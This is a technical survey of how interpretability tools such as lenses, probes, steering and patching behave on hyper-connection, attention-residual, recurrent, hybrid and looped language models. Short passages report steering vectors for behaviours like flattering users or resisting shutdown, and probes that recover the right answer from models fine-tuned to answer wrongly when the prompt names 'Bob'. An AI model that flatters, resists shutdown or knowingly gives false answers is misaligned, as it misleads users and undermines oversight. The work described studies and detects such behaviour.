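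Any score based on ranks needs a token-frequency baseline, which is a fixed list of tokens ordered by how common they are in text and scored the same way as a lens. Common tokens are often the right answer, so this list can score well even though it is the same for every prompt. The GPT-2 experimenter ran into this problem after setting all but the largest 1% of the entries in $J_l$ to zero. The trimmed lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but it had only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Counting the distinct top tokens takes one line of code and would expose the same fault in any lens.

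## Is there one residual stream whose coordinates stay the same?

The logit lens works only if a direction keeps its meaning from the middle of the model to the end. Anyone who fits a probe or a steering vector at layer 12 and uses it at layer 20 makes a similar assumption. A shared residual stream doesn't guarantee that directions keep their meaning, because each layer has its own weights (except in models that run the same layers several times). Some large models from 2026 don't have a single shared vector. DeepSeek-V4 carries four in parallel, and in other designs each layer assembles its input from the stored outputs of earlier layers.

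### Drift from layer to layer

Belrose, whose team built the tuned lens, uses the name representational drift for a change in how successive layers represent the same features. Belrose and colleagues measured it in Pythia 12B by comparing covariance matrices. A layer's covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies over a sample of text, and which coordinates rise and fall together. For two layers with covariance matrices $A$ and $B$, they computed the Frobenius cosine:

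$$\frac{\langle A, B\rangle_F}{\|A\|_F\,\|B\|_F}$$

The numerator multiplies the matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator removes the effect of overall size, so two layers score 1 if their matrices differ only in scale, as when one layer has longer vectors.

The raw comparison mostly reflected two coordinates that appear at layer 4 with enough variance to dominate the covariance. Once Belrose and colleagues removed them, the similarity between layers declined smoothly with the distance between them. They also found that the covariance often changes sharply at the final layer, which is a problem for the logit lens because it treats every layer as though it were the last.

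An outlier coordinate can hide the difference between two vectors. For example, $(100, 1, 0)$ and $(100, 0, 1)$ have a cosine of $10{,}000/10{,}001 \approx 0.9999$, but without the first coordinate they become $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are orthogonal. A high cosine between two raw activations therefore means little until someone checks how much of it comes from one or two coordinates.

To test whether drift affects a tool, Belrose and colleagues applied the tuned lens's map for one layer to another layer and measured how much the lens's loss rose. The loss rose only slightly between neighbouring layers and more between layers with less similar covariances, with a Spearman correlation of −0.78 between covariance similarity and the rise in loss. It also rose more when a map trained on a layer with the outlier coordinates was applied to a layer without them than in the reverse direction.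 Covariance similarity can't predict this difference because it is the same in both directions.

The covariance test can miss drift. Suppose all the coordinates at two layers vary equally and independently, but two of them have swapped meanings at the second layer. Both covariance matrices are then multiples of the identity, so their Frobenius cosine is 1, yet a probe trained on the first layer to detect one of the swapped concepts would detect the other at the second. A high score therefore doesn't show that the coordinates match, though a low one is a useful warning. Moving the tool itself and measuring its loss is a more direct test.

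### Massive activations

Outliers like those in Pythia are common. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* defines a massive activation as a value, at one token and one coordinate, that is very large and rare among its neighbours. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), these values exceed typical ones by several orders of magnitude, persist across layers and hardly depend on the text, so they act like a constant added to the model's computation. They tend to occur with attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first in the text, that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content.

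*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces massive activations to one layer, where the normalisation and feed-forward weights produce them. Residual connections then carry them through the rest of the model. The outliers in Pythia 12B appear suddenly, which fits this account.

A new architecture doesn't necessarily get rid of massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested models of 160 and 290 million parameters that had a separate, protected channel for the answer. The usual outlier at the first token formed again inside that channel, and pressure to keep the channel sparse made the outlier stronger.

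A search for extreme values can miss a coordinate that is consistently larger than the others. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes a model with no prominent massive activations, whose largest residual activation was only 38.5. One coordinate was still consistently larger than all the others across tokens. Averaging the absolute value of each coordinate over many tokens would find it.

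Outliers affect the logit lens through the final normalisation. RMSNorm, the most common kind, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. For $(100, 1, 0)$ this divisor is about 57.7, so the second entry shrinks from 1 to 0.017. If the first entry were 0 instead of 100, the second would become 1.73. If the outlier coordinate has little effect on the unembedding, the lens gives nearly equal scores to every word at that token, even though the rest of the vector hasn't changed.

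They also make it harder to choose the strength of a steering vector. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) measured the average length of the residual vector at the steered layer as about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. A steering vector of length 10 is 29% of the average length in the Llama model and 0.6% in the Qwen model. The length can also vary within a run. In the Qwen model, it averaged only about 840 on the tokens the model generated. It is safer to set the strength as a fraction of the length at the steered positions, using the median so that a few extreme tokens don't distort it.

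### What post-norm changes

In a post-norm model, each layer normalises the running total itself. Let $s_k$ be the number that layer $k$ divides by. Leaving out the other learned parts of the normalisation, the last vector is

$$h_L = \frac{h_0}{s_0 s_1 \cdots s_{L-1}} + \sum_{k=0}^{L-1} \frac{F_k(h_k)}{s_k s_{k+1} \cdots s_{L-1}}$$

If two layers both divide by 2, the result is $h_0/4 + F_0/4 + F_1/2$. Direct logit attribution is still possible if the user holds every divisor at its value for that input, but each layer's contribution needs its own factor. Code written for pre-norm models would weight both layers equally, which would overstate the first layer's contribution relative to the second's by a factor of 2.

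The normalisation usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. These gains stretch some coordinates and shrink others at every layer, so a vector can change direction even if the layer adds nothing to it. OLMo 2 has neither problem, because it normalises only what each layer adds. Belrose and colleagues note that the logit lens and the tuned lens are designed mainly for pre-norm models. Their findings on outliers may not carry over to models without pre-norm either, since recent analyses identify pre-norm as central to the link between massive activations and attention sinks.

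### Hyper-connections

Hyper-connections replace the single vector at each token with $n$ parallel streams. If the streams are the rows of a matrix $X_l$, the update is

$$X_{l+1} = M_l X_l + w_l\,F_l(r_l X_l)$$

Here $l$ counts attention and MLP sublayers separately. The read map $r_l$ is a row of $n$ weights that combines the streams into the sublayer's input, a single vector of ordinary width. The write map $w_l$ is a column of $n$ weights that sets how much of the sublayer's output each stream receives. The residual mixer $M_l$ is an $n \times n$ matrix that recombines the existing streams. With one stream and all three maps equal to 1, the update becomes the usual $h + F(h)$.

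Suppose there are two streams, $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, the read map weights both by 0.5, and the mixer is the identity. The sublayer receives $(1, 1)$. If it outputs $(1, 0)$ and writes only to the first stream, the streams become $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. A tool that reads only the second stream would show no change.

Both versions of DeepSeek-V4, Flash and Pro, use four streams. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that training with unconstrained hyper-connections often became numerically unstable when the company stacked many layers. DeepSeek therefore uses manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), which require the mixer to be doubly stochastic, meaning its entries can't be negative and every row and column must sum to 1. Repeated mixing then can't amplify the signal. The model computes all three maps partly from the current token's streams, so they can change with the input.

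The model starts by copying the token's embedding into all four streams. After the last block, a learned head combines them into one vector, which then goes through the final normalisation and the unembedding, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes. An ordinary logit lens has no equivalent of this head, so applying the unembedding to one of the four streams gives it an input it never receives when the model runs normally.

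Direct logit attribution still works, with an adjustment. Hold all the maps at their values for one input, and let the row $c$ contain the head's four weights. Sublayer $k$ then contributes $g_k F_k$ to the merged vector, where

$$g_k = c\,M_{L-1} M_{L-2} \cdots M_{k+1}\,w_k$$

and $L$ is the number of sublayers. This product is a single number, so each sublayer's output keeps its direction and only needs rescaling. Code that adds up the raw outputs without these factors will get the shares wrong.

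### How DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses its four streams

The equations permit many arrangements, from four equal streams to one working stream and three idle ones. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, measured which of these DeepSeek-V4-Flash had learned. They recorded the maps at all 86 sublayers on 512 passages of web text, and summarised each read or write map by its effective number of streams. If $p_j$ is the share of the weight on stream $j$, this number is

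$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

The measure is 4 when all four streams have equal weight and 1 when a single stream has all the weight. It averaged 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing. An average near 2 doesn't necessarily mean that a sublayer uses two streams and ignores the others, since shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 also give about 1.9.

The dominant stream changes with depth. Stream 0 or 1 had the largest read weight at 32 of the 44 sublayers in layers 0–21, and stream 2 or 3 had it at 36 of the 42 in layers 22–42. At 38% of sublayers, the main stream for reading wasn't the main stream for writing. A tool attached to one stream throughout would therefore follow the dominant stream in only some of the layers.

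The streams also contain different things. They start as identical copies, but from layer 1 onwards the average cosine similarity between pairs of streams was 0.404. Zhao and colleagues computed this on the full vectors, so if the streams share outlier coordinates, their other coordinates could be even less alike.

To find out how much of this structure matters, they changed the maps in the trained model and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

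| Change to the model | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Keep the three largest read weights for each token | 2.4% |
| Keep the two largest read weights | 12.1% |
| Keep the three largest write weights | 2.7% |
| Keep the two largest write weights | 14.0% |
| Replace the mixers in layers 22–42 with the identity | 1.9% |
| Replace the mixers in layers 0–21 with the identity | 41.4% |
| Replace the mixers in layers 0–21 with their averages | 0.2% |

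Keeping only two write weights also cut the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 96% to 58%. An effective count of about two clearly doesn't justify discarding two streams.

In the second half of the model, the mixers keep the streams mostly separate, so it makes sense to track stream 2 from layer 25 to layer 40. In the first half, they mix the streams, but in nearly the same way for every token, so a researcher could use the average mixers to work out where a direction in one stream ends up a few layers later. This evidence comes from one checkpoint and a handful of benchmarks, and mixing that matters only on rare inputs would barely change an average.

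### A finding from small models that did not carry over

*Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) had earlier suggested a simpler picture. In its small four-stream models, which Zhao and colleagues put at 120 and 360 million parameters, one stream supplied most of what the layers read and received most of what they wrote, and its vectors grew much longer than the others'. From layer 4 onwards, that stream also held most of the interpretable features identified with a sparse crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for all the streams together.

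If that held in general, users could apply a single-stream tool to the dominant stream as before. This would fail on DeepSeek-V4-Flash because no stream dominates throughout.

Size may not be the reason, because the small models also had different training data and a different way of building the mixer. Alimaskina and colleagues weakened the dominance by starting each stream with a slightly different scaling of the embedding instead of an exact copy. Since such a small change affects the outcome, how a model uses its streams has to be measured on each model.

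In the small models, as in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mixing fades after the early layers. Alimaskina and colleagues also trained models with five out of every six mixers fixed at the identity, and perplexity on held-out text from the training source hardly changed. That result is hard to compare with the 41% increase above, because their models could adapt to the fixed mixers during training, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's mixers were replaced after training.

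### Similar streams are not interchangeable

A user might save work by measuring how similar the streams are and treating close matches as duplicates. *Ablate and Rescue* tested this on a four-stream mHC model with 781 million parameters. It measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two sets of vectors arrange the same inputs. In the middle layers, the streams fell into two groups of similar streams.

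The experiment then set two streams to zero at a given layer, restored one of them, and measured how far the output returned to normal. If $D_{-i,-j}$ is the KL divergence from the original output with both streams missing, and $D_{+i,-j}$ is the divergence after restoring stream $i$, the recovery is

$$1 - \frac{D_{+i,-j}}{D_{-i,-j}}$$

Restoring stream 0 recovered 81% of the loss, and restoring stream 2 recovered 75%. Streams 1 and 3 were also fairly similar by CKA, but restoring stream 3 recovered 82% and restoring stream 1 only 67%. A probe might work equally well on streams 1 and 3, even though the model's output depends more on stream 3.

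These percentages are averages over layers, and zeroing a stream may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. The model was also weak. It passed the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so the results are more about its general predictions than its recall of facts. But the gap between streams 1 and 3 is large enough to rule out using CKA as a shortcut.

A lens can also make the streams look interchangeable. Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, added mHC to a trained OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters and applied the logit lens to each stream separately. On completions where the model was confident, they found no sign that the streams had specialised, but when they disabled the streams one at a time, the effect on the answer varied by stream and by prompt. The model was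 first trained with a single stream, so its streams may look more alike than those of a model trained with four from the start.

### Attention residuals

Another group of models drops the running total. With attention residuals, each layer chooses how much to take from every earlier output. Let $v_0$ be the token's embedding and $v_i$ the output of layer $i$, again counting attention and MLP sublayers separately. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, write the input to layer $l$ as

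$$x_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\big(q_l^\top\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\big(q_l^\top\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)}$$

with a slightly different numbering for $q_l$, a vector that each layer learns in training. The weights are positive and sum to 1. A standard transformer gives every earlier output a weight of exactly 1, whereas here a layer can all but ignore a source by giving it a low weight.

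The inputs to layers 10 and 11 are now blends of stored outputs with different weights, so they can look very different even if every feature has kept its direction. Comparing the covariance of successive inputs could therefore mistake a difference in weights for drift in the features' directions. The stored outputs are a better place to look for drift.

Full attention residuals require keeping every earlier output in memory, so large models tend to use block attention residuals, which need less. These add up the outputs within each group of layers, and later layers attend to the group totals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that does this with groups of four transformer blocks. Within a group, the partial sum grows by addition, like an ordinary residual stream, but each layer's input is still a blend of that sum and the totals from earlier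 groups.

### Reading the routing weights

The weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ can be read directly, and Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested whether they show where each layer gets its information. The test used a model with 0.6 billion parameters that had learned block attention residuals from scratch. The model had to look up a value in a short list of pairs and choose among four answers. Javadov removed one kind of source at a time, scaled up the remaining weights so that they still summed to 1, and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer.

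| Source | Weight in attention | Drop when removed | Weight in MLPs | Drop when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 6.38 |
| Current partial group | 0.34 | 2.44 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| Latest completed group | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Older groups | 0.37 | 1.89 | 0.08 | −0.19 |

The weights poorly predict the effects. In the MLPs, the embedding had less than half the weight of the current group but five times its effect. Nearly all of the embedding's effect came from the first third of the layers. The latest completed group received about a tenth of the weight, and removing it had almost no effect.

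Javadov's control supports the same point. He loaded an ordinary Qwen3 model into the same software, with a fixed rule that gave most of the weight to the current group. The model had never learned any routing, but the software still reported routing weights, averaging 0.84 for that group. These weights came from the rule and contained no information about how the model worked.

The test used one trained model, which was right only 54% of the time on an artificial task. Also, a source with no measured effect might still carry information that another source can replace. The results do show that looking only at the weights can give the wrong answer about where a layer gets its information, so finding out requires removing sources and measuring the effect.

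### Choosing a vector, and checking the choice

*Depth Memory* describes all these architectures with two operations, reading and writing. This helps to explain why the choice of vector is new. A residual stream is both the state that persists from layer to layer and what the next layer reads. In a standard pre-norm transformer, one vector serves as both (apart from the normalisation), so older tools did not require a choice. In the newer designs, the persistent state and the next layer's input are different objects.

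| Design | Lens | Probe | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm, one stream | The stream, with the final normalisation | The stream | Add to the stream |
| Original post-norm | The stream, already normalised | The stream | Add after the normalisation |
| Hyper-connections | The streams, merged by the model's own head | All streams together, or the blend a layer reads | Add the same vector to every stream |
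| Attention residuals | The sources so far, merged as the model merges them before its unembedding | A stored output, or the blend a layer reads | Add to a stored output |

The logit lens is supposed to show what the model would output if it stopped early. In DeepSeek-V4, the closest equivalent is to pass the middle layer's four streams through the final head. The head learned its weights on streams from the end of the model, so it may give too little weight to streams that matter more in earlier layers. The blend that the next sublayer reads is a reasonable second choice. If the two methods disagree, the finding depends on which vector was used, and the write-up needs to say so. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a newer model, both methods give the same vector. According to Raschka, each sublayer computes the read weights for the next one, and the final merge uses the last set.

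A probe can be trained on all four streams together to test whether the information is anywhere in the model's state at that layer, or on the blend to test whether a particular sublayer receives it. Using all four streams gives the probe four times as many inputs, so it can fit noise more easily. Researchers therefore need to compare a higher score with that of a probe trained on shuffled labels before treating it as a discovery.

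A steering vector has to persist across layers, but in a hyper-connection model, a vector added only to the blend directly affects one sublayer and persists only through what that sublayer writes back. If the user adds the same vector to all four streams, the mixers leave it unchanged, because each row of a mixer sums to 1. Each later sublayer receives the vector multiplied by the sum of that sublayer's read weights, so the user still needs to measure its strength. With attention residuals, adding a vector to a stored output makes the vector available to every later layer. It also changes how much weight those layers give to that output, because the weights depend on the output.

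Two quick tests show whether the code has the right vector. At the last layer, the chosen vector must reproduce the model's scores exactly, apart from rounding. At a middle layer, the user can recompute the next sublayer's input from the saved state and compare it with the input the sublayer received. The size of the saved array is also a clue. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the four streams together have 16,384 entries per token, and the merged vector has 4,096. Software differs in which one it returns. vLLM, a program for running models, keeps a buffer of the unmerged streams, while the "hidden_states" output in NVIDIA's version of the model is the merged vector.

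A model can pass these tests even if its coordinates change between layers. To check whether they change, the user can fit the tool at one layer, apply it at several others, and plot the loss with and without the outlier coordinates. If the model has several streams, the user also has to remove and restore each one, because the model's answer may not depend on the stream where a probe scores best.

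## Do the tools work on recurrent and looped models?

A recurrent network repeatedly applies the same operation to its own previous result. Mamba and RWKV are recurrent over tokens, because each layer keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it with every token. Looped transformers are recurrent over depth, because they run the same layers several times on each token before predicting the next one. Both kinds of model have a residual stream, so most tools run on them without an error. But in Mamba and RWKV, some information is stored in the memory, which a tool attached to the residual stream doesn't read. In a looped model, a lens may work within one pass through the layers but fail between passes.

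### A memory beside the stream

An attention layer keeps a separate entry for every earlier token and compares the current token with each of them. A recurrent layer has one memory for the whole text so far. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, give a rule for Mamba-2, a common type of recurrent layer, that amounts to

$$M_t = a_t M_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad \mathrm{result}_t = M_t^\top q_t$$

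At token $t$, the layer shrinks the old memory $M_{t-1}$ by a factor $a_t$, stores the value $v_t$ under the key $k_t$, and looks up whatever matches the query $q_t$. Suppose it has stored a vector for "garden" under the key $(1, 0)$ and a vector for "kitchen" under $(0, 1)$. These two vectors are the rows of the memory, and the query $(1, 0)$ returns the "garden" vector. Other designs update the memory differently. For example, *SPARE* (2026) describes Gated DeltaNet as checking what the memory already holds under the new key and writing only a correction.

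After some further processing, the layer adds the result of its lookup to the residual stream, as an attention layer would. The logit lens's formula still holds because it needs only a sum of contributions, however they are computed. But tools that rely on attention patterns can't be applied directly, because the layer doesn't produce any. *LaTIM* (2025) rewrote Mamba's computation as contributions from one token to another so that it could apply an attention-based method.

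### Steering, lenses and probes on Mamba and RWKV

In April 2024, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose published *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, the first broad test of whether interpretability tools used on transformers also work on recurrent models. They applied three tools to Mamba and RWKV. Their closest comparison was between Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text.

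"Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?" made steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as flattering the user or resisting shutdown. The vector for a behaviour was the average activation on answers that showed it minus the average on answers that didn't. Adding the vector changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. Flattery hardly changed in either. In the larger pair, steering had a smaller but steadier effect on RWKV-v5 7B than on Llama 2 7B, where stronger steering sometimes had a weaker effect. These results use the layer that worked best at each steering strength, so they overstate the effect a user would get from a layer chosen in advance.

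The same subtraction works on the recurrent memory. Steering the memory changed both models' behaviour, and steering the memory and the stream together had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the two separate effects added together. This makes sense because a vector added to the stream also changes what the layers write into memory. A practical advantage of steering the memory is that the change persists. Paulo and colleagues altered RWKV's memory once, just before the response, using the difference between an instruction to use French and one to write in English. The model then wrote a story about dogs in French. The evidence for this is a handful of sample stories, with no measured success rate.

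The tuned lens worked well on three sizes of Mamba and one of RWKV. It predicted text better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. The logit lens did much worse in Mamba's early layers, where it mostly returned the input token, than in RWKV's. Paulo and colleagues attribute the difference to Mamba's tied embeddings. Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into scores at the end, so a vector that has barely changed decodes to the token it came from. Recurrence can't explain the difference, since both models are recurrent, and a transformer with tied embeddings could have the same problem. A model's configuration file shows whether its embeddings are tied.

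For the third tool, they fine-tuned copies of Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer wrongly when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and correctly when it contained "Alice". They trained probes on easy Alice prompts and tested them on hard Bob prompts, to see whether a probe could recover the right answer while the model gave the wrong one. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. Logistic regression scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on BTLM, and a probe built from the difference between two averages scored 0.78 and 0.75. On modular addition and squaring, the probes were close to guessing for both models. A detector meant to flag the Bob prompts as unusual did slightly worse on Mamba than on BTLM.

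These results are evidence that tools transfer if they only read from the stream or add to it. They provide less evidence about tools that trace a computation step by step, which Paulo and colleagues did not try.

### Tracing a circuit in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters. Each prompt names three friends and says that two of them gave a necklace to somebody, and the model has to name the third. Patching each layer's input at each token pointed to layers 0 and 39 as important for the task.

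Researchers can find out where information moves between tokens in a transformer by patching the attention layers. Mamba has two routes between tokens, the recurrent memory and a short convolution that mixes each token with its neighbours. The memory takes its input from the convolution, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could block both routes by patching the convolution's input. They blocked both routes in every layer, then restored layers one at a time until the model could do the task again. Layer 39 was always the first they had to restore. In 82% of cases they never had to restore layer 0, which suggests that for this task layer 0 usually processes each token separately.

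In layer 39, the convolution also shifts each name one position forward before the name enters the memory. Someone who edited the memory's input at the name's original position would change the wrong vector, see little effect, and might conclude that the memory doesn't store names. At the shifted position, subtracting the average vector for one name and adding the average for another changed the model's answer more than 95% of the time.

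Activation patching and its gradient-based approximation worked on Mamba, but only after the researchers had identified where the architecture puts information. This evidence comes from one task on one small model. In a late 2026 review of the wider literature, Barez and colleagues write that such adaptations have had "varying success" and that how to trace causes through recurrent memories is still an open question.

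### Hybrids

Many newer models mix recurrent and attention layers. Qwen3.6-27B has 64 layers in sixteen identical groups, each with three recurrent layers (Gated DeltaNet) and one attention layer. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H has 52 layers, of which only four are attention layers.

Kale and colleagues patched twelve hybrid and ordinary models to see what each of the two kinds of layer does. In one story, the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the office. In another, Alice is in the garden. They asked where the ball was in the first story, then copied the residual vector at the last token into a run on the second story. The second run's answer should move towards "office" if the vector already held the answer, and towards "garden" if it held only the name "Alice", because the model would still have to look up where she is.

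In Nemotron-H, copying the vector just before the last attention layer favoured "garden", and copying it just after favoured "office". The recurrent layers carried the name to that attention layer, which converted it into a place. An attention layer made this conversion in every model tested. A linear probe could still decode the name after the conversion in all twelve models, even in hybrids where the name no longer affected the lookup. Without the patching experiment, the probe's accuracy would suggest that the model was still using the name.

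In these models, a patch at the last token leaves the memory of the original text in place, and later recurrent layers combine that memory with the new vector. To test the memory separately, Kale and colleagues replaced it in the layers after the last attention layer with the memory from a prompt in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of seven hybrids, this raised the odds of the swapped prompt's answer, by a factor of 2.7 in Nemotron-H and by less in the other three. The top answer usually stayed the same because attention had already made it much more likely.

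The architecture doesn't predict which hybrids use this second route. Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 has the same type of memory and showed no effect, while Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, which NVIDIA made by pruning and distilling the 12B model, showed one. In Nemotron-H itself, the effect disappeared when the facts were numbers instead of places. Anyone patching a new hybrid therefore has to swap the memory as well as the stream on the task being studied before concluding that the stream accounts for the answer.

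### Two kinds of looped model

According to *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026), most looped language models follow the design of either Ouro or Huginn. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) calls Ouro a carry loop because the prompt enters once and then exists only in the vectors passed from one loop to the next. It calls Huginn a re-read loop because Huginn starts from random numbers and receives the prompt again at every loop.

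| | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated layers | All 48, run 4 times | A core of 4, run 16 times in the study below |
| Other layers | None | 2 before the core and 2 after it |
| Layer runs per token | 192 | 68 |
| Prompt | Enters once | Enters at every pass |
| Training | Predicts the next token at the end of every loop | Predicts it only after the last layer |

Wenlong Wang and Fergal Reid fitted J-lenses to both models in September 2026, in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Their baseline was Qwen3.6-27B, which they call a standard transformer. None of its layers repeat, but three quarters of them are recurrent over tokens, so it controls for looping but not for recurrence in general. The J-lens's successes on this model, including those in Neel Nanda's replication, are also evidence that the lens transfers to a hybrid.

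### Unrolling the loops

A J-lens needs a source layer and a target layer, but in a looped model "layer 10" refers to several different moments. Wang and Reid solved this by treating every run of a layer as a layer of its own:

1. Number the runs in order. Counting from zero, layer $l$ in loop $s$ of Ouro becomes run $48s + l$, so layer 10 in the third loop is run 106.
2. Record the residual vector at every run, and not just at the last one, which is all that ordinary recording code keeps.
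3. Choose a target run and fit the J-lens as usual, averaging the derivatives taken through every run in between.

The unrolling is exact, because running 48 layers four times is the same calculation as running 192 layers with repeating weights. The averaging is an approximation, and it gets worse with distance. A small change in the source has much the same effect on every prompt when the target is near, but many layers away the effect varies by prompt, so the effects largely cancel in the average. In Ouro, the average matrix measured 1.24 one layer from its target and between 0.13 and 0.3 at distances of more than a loop, on a scale where the identity matrix measures 1.

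### The concept that did not cross the boundary

On an ordinary model, the lens's target is the last layer. With that target, the lens showed only punctuation throughout Ouro's first three loops. Wang and Reid then fitted separate lenses aimed at the end of each loop and tried them on a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The first loop's lens showed words such as "footwear" and "shoe", and the lenses from the second loop onwards showed "Italy", which appears nowhere in the prompt. The early loops did contain relevant content, but the original lens had failed to map it to the last layer.

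Distance alone could explain this failure, so they tracked "Italy" over comparable distances. For each row of the table, they first confirmed that both the source and the target represented the concept. They then applied the average derivative to the source vector and checked whether they could still recover "Italy" at the target. The cosine measures how closely the states match overall.

| Path | Layer runs apart | Cosine | "Italy" recoverable? |
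|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, middle layers to target | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle of a loop to the end of that loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle of loop 2 to middle of loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

The path across Ouro's loop boundary has a better cosine than Qwen's and covers a similar distance, yet the concept can't be read on the other side. Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training. Because the model is trained to predict the next token at the end of every loop, its vectors there line up with the vocabulary, and the next loop converts them back into an internal form. This conversion varies too much with context for one average matrix to capture. Huginn has no training objective between passes, and the same concept stays readable from pass to pass as long as the lens's target is nearby.

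The table follows one concept through one riddle, which is thin evidence for a general rule, but interventions support the same conclusion. When Wang and Reid swapped one concept for another in Ouro's middle layers, the answer changed to match in 38% of trials if they made the swap in loops 2, 3 and 4, but in only 21% if they made it in loop 2 alone. After the early swap, the later loops often restored the original answer, so a user who wants to steer Ouro should expect to intervene in every remaining loop. The later loops can't restore everything, since removing one concept's direction in loop 2 changed none of 42 correct answers, but removing the ten directions that best described each vector left only 6 of the 42 correct.

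Ouro's training also makes the logit lens, an older tool, more useful. At the end of the third loop, the lens's top word matches the model's final choice for 92% of tokens. Olszowiec and colleagues argue that reading the end of a loop needs no approximation, because the output layers sit directly after every loop just as they do after the last. They tested eight looped models this way. In six of them, 76–89% of the answer tokens had already settled after the first pass, compared with only 33% in Huginn. These readings show which word the model would output if it stopped there, so they can't replace a J-lens for finding intermediate concepts such as "Italy".

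### A reach of two passes, and a false trend

Each of Huginn's lenses reached back about two passes through the core from its target, whichever pass that was. In a single run on a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, a lens aimed at the end of pass 4 ranked "Tokyo" first at passes 2 and 3. A lens aimed at pass 8 ranked it first at pass 7, and one aimed at pass 12 did so at passes 10 and 11. A researcher with only one lens would have concluded that "Tokyo" emerges at one particular depth in Huginn, but that depth would have depended on the lens's target.

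"Tokyo" is readable at every depth, but Huginn evidently keeps recomputing it from the prompt rather than storing it. When Wang and Reid replaced the re-supplied prompt partway through with one that differed by a word, the output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when they made the change at pass 12 of 16.

Uneven targets can also produce a trend that isn't in the model. Suppose a concept is equally strong in passes 1 to 4, and a lens loses half its sensitivity with each pass between source and target. If the target is the end of pass 4, the lens would show the concept at an eighth of its strength in pass 1, a quarter in pass 2, half in pass 3 and full strength in pass 4. The concept would appear to grow stronger with each pass.

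Something similar happened with Huginn. Wang and Reid counted how many of the lens's top eight words at each layer were related to the prompt. With lenses aimed at only four of the passes, the count rose with depth because the later layers were closer to their targets. They then added twelve more lenses so that every pass had a target at its end. The total count rose from 638 to 1,622, and the number of layers with no related words fell from 32 to zero. The count no longer rose through the middle of the model, where it stayed between 86 and 108 words per pass. It was low in the first pass and jumped in the closing layers.

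The same error can occur with an ordinary model. Its J-lens usually has one target, the last layer, so the early layers are always the furthest from it. When readings get clearer with depth, some of the improvement may come from the shorter distance to the target.

On Huginn, a set of lenses fitted for one pass can serve the others without refitting, because lenses fitted for two different passes were almost identical (a cosine of 0.9991) when each source was equally far from its own target. Shifting one of them by a single pass reduced the cosine to 0.43.

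### Two lenses on the same vector

The choice of lens can matter as much as its target. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) decoded Huginn's vectors on simple arithmetic questions with both the logit lens and the coda lens. The coda lens first runs the vector through the model's two closing layers, as the model normally does with its final vector.

The two lenses gave different results for the same vectors. After the core's fourth layer, the logit lens produced unrelated words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens produced digits. After the first layer, the logit lens produced digits, while the coda lens produced words such as "answer" and "clarification". Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output goes to both the next pass and the closing layers. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) offer a broader reason in *A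 Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. In many looped models, each layer settles on its own fixed point, so the vector moves round a cycle instead of approaching one final state. In those models, comparing the same layer across passes is safer than comparing neighbouring layers.

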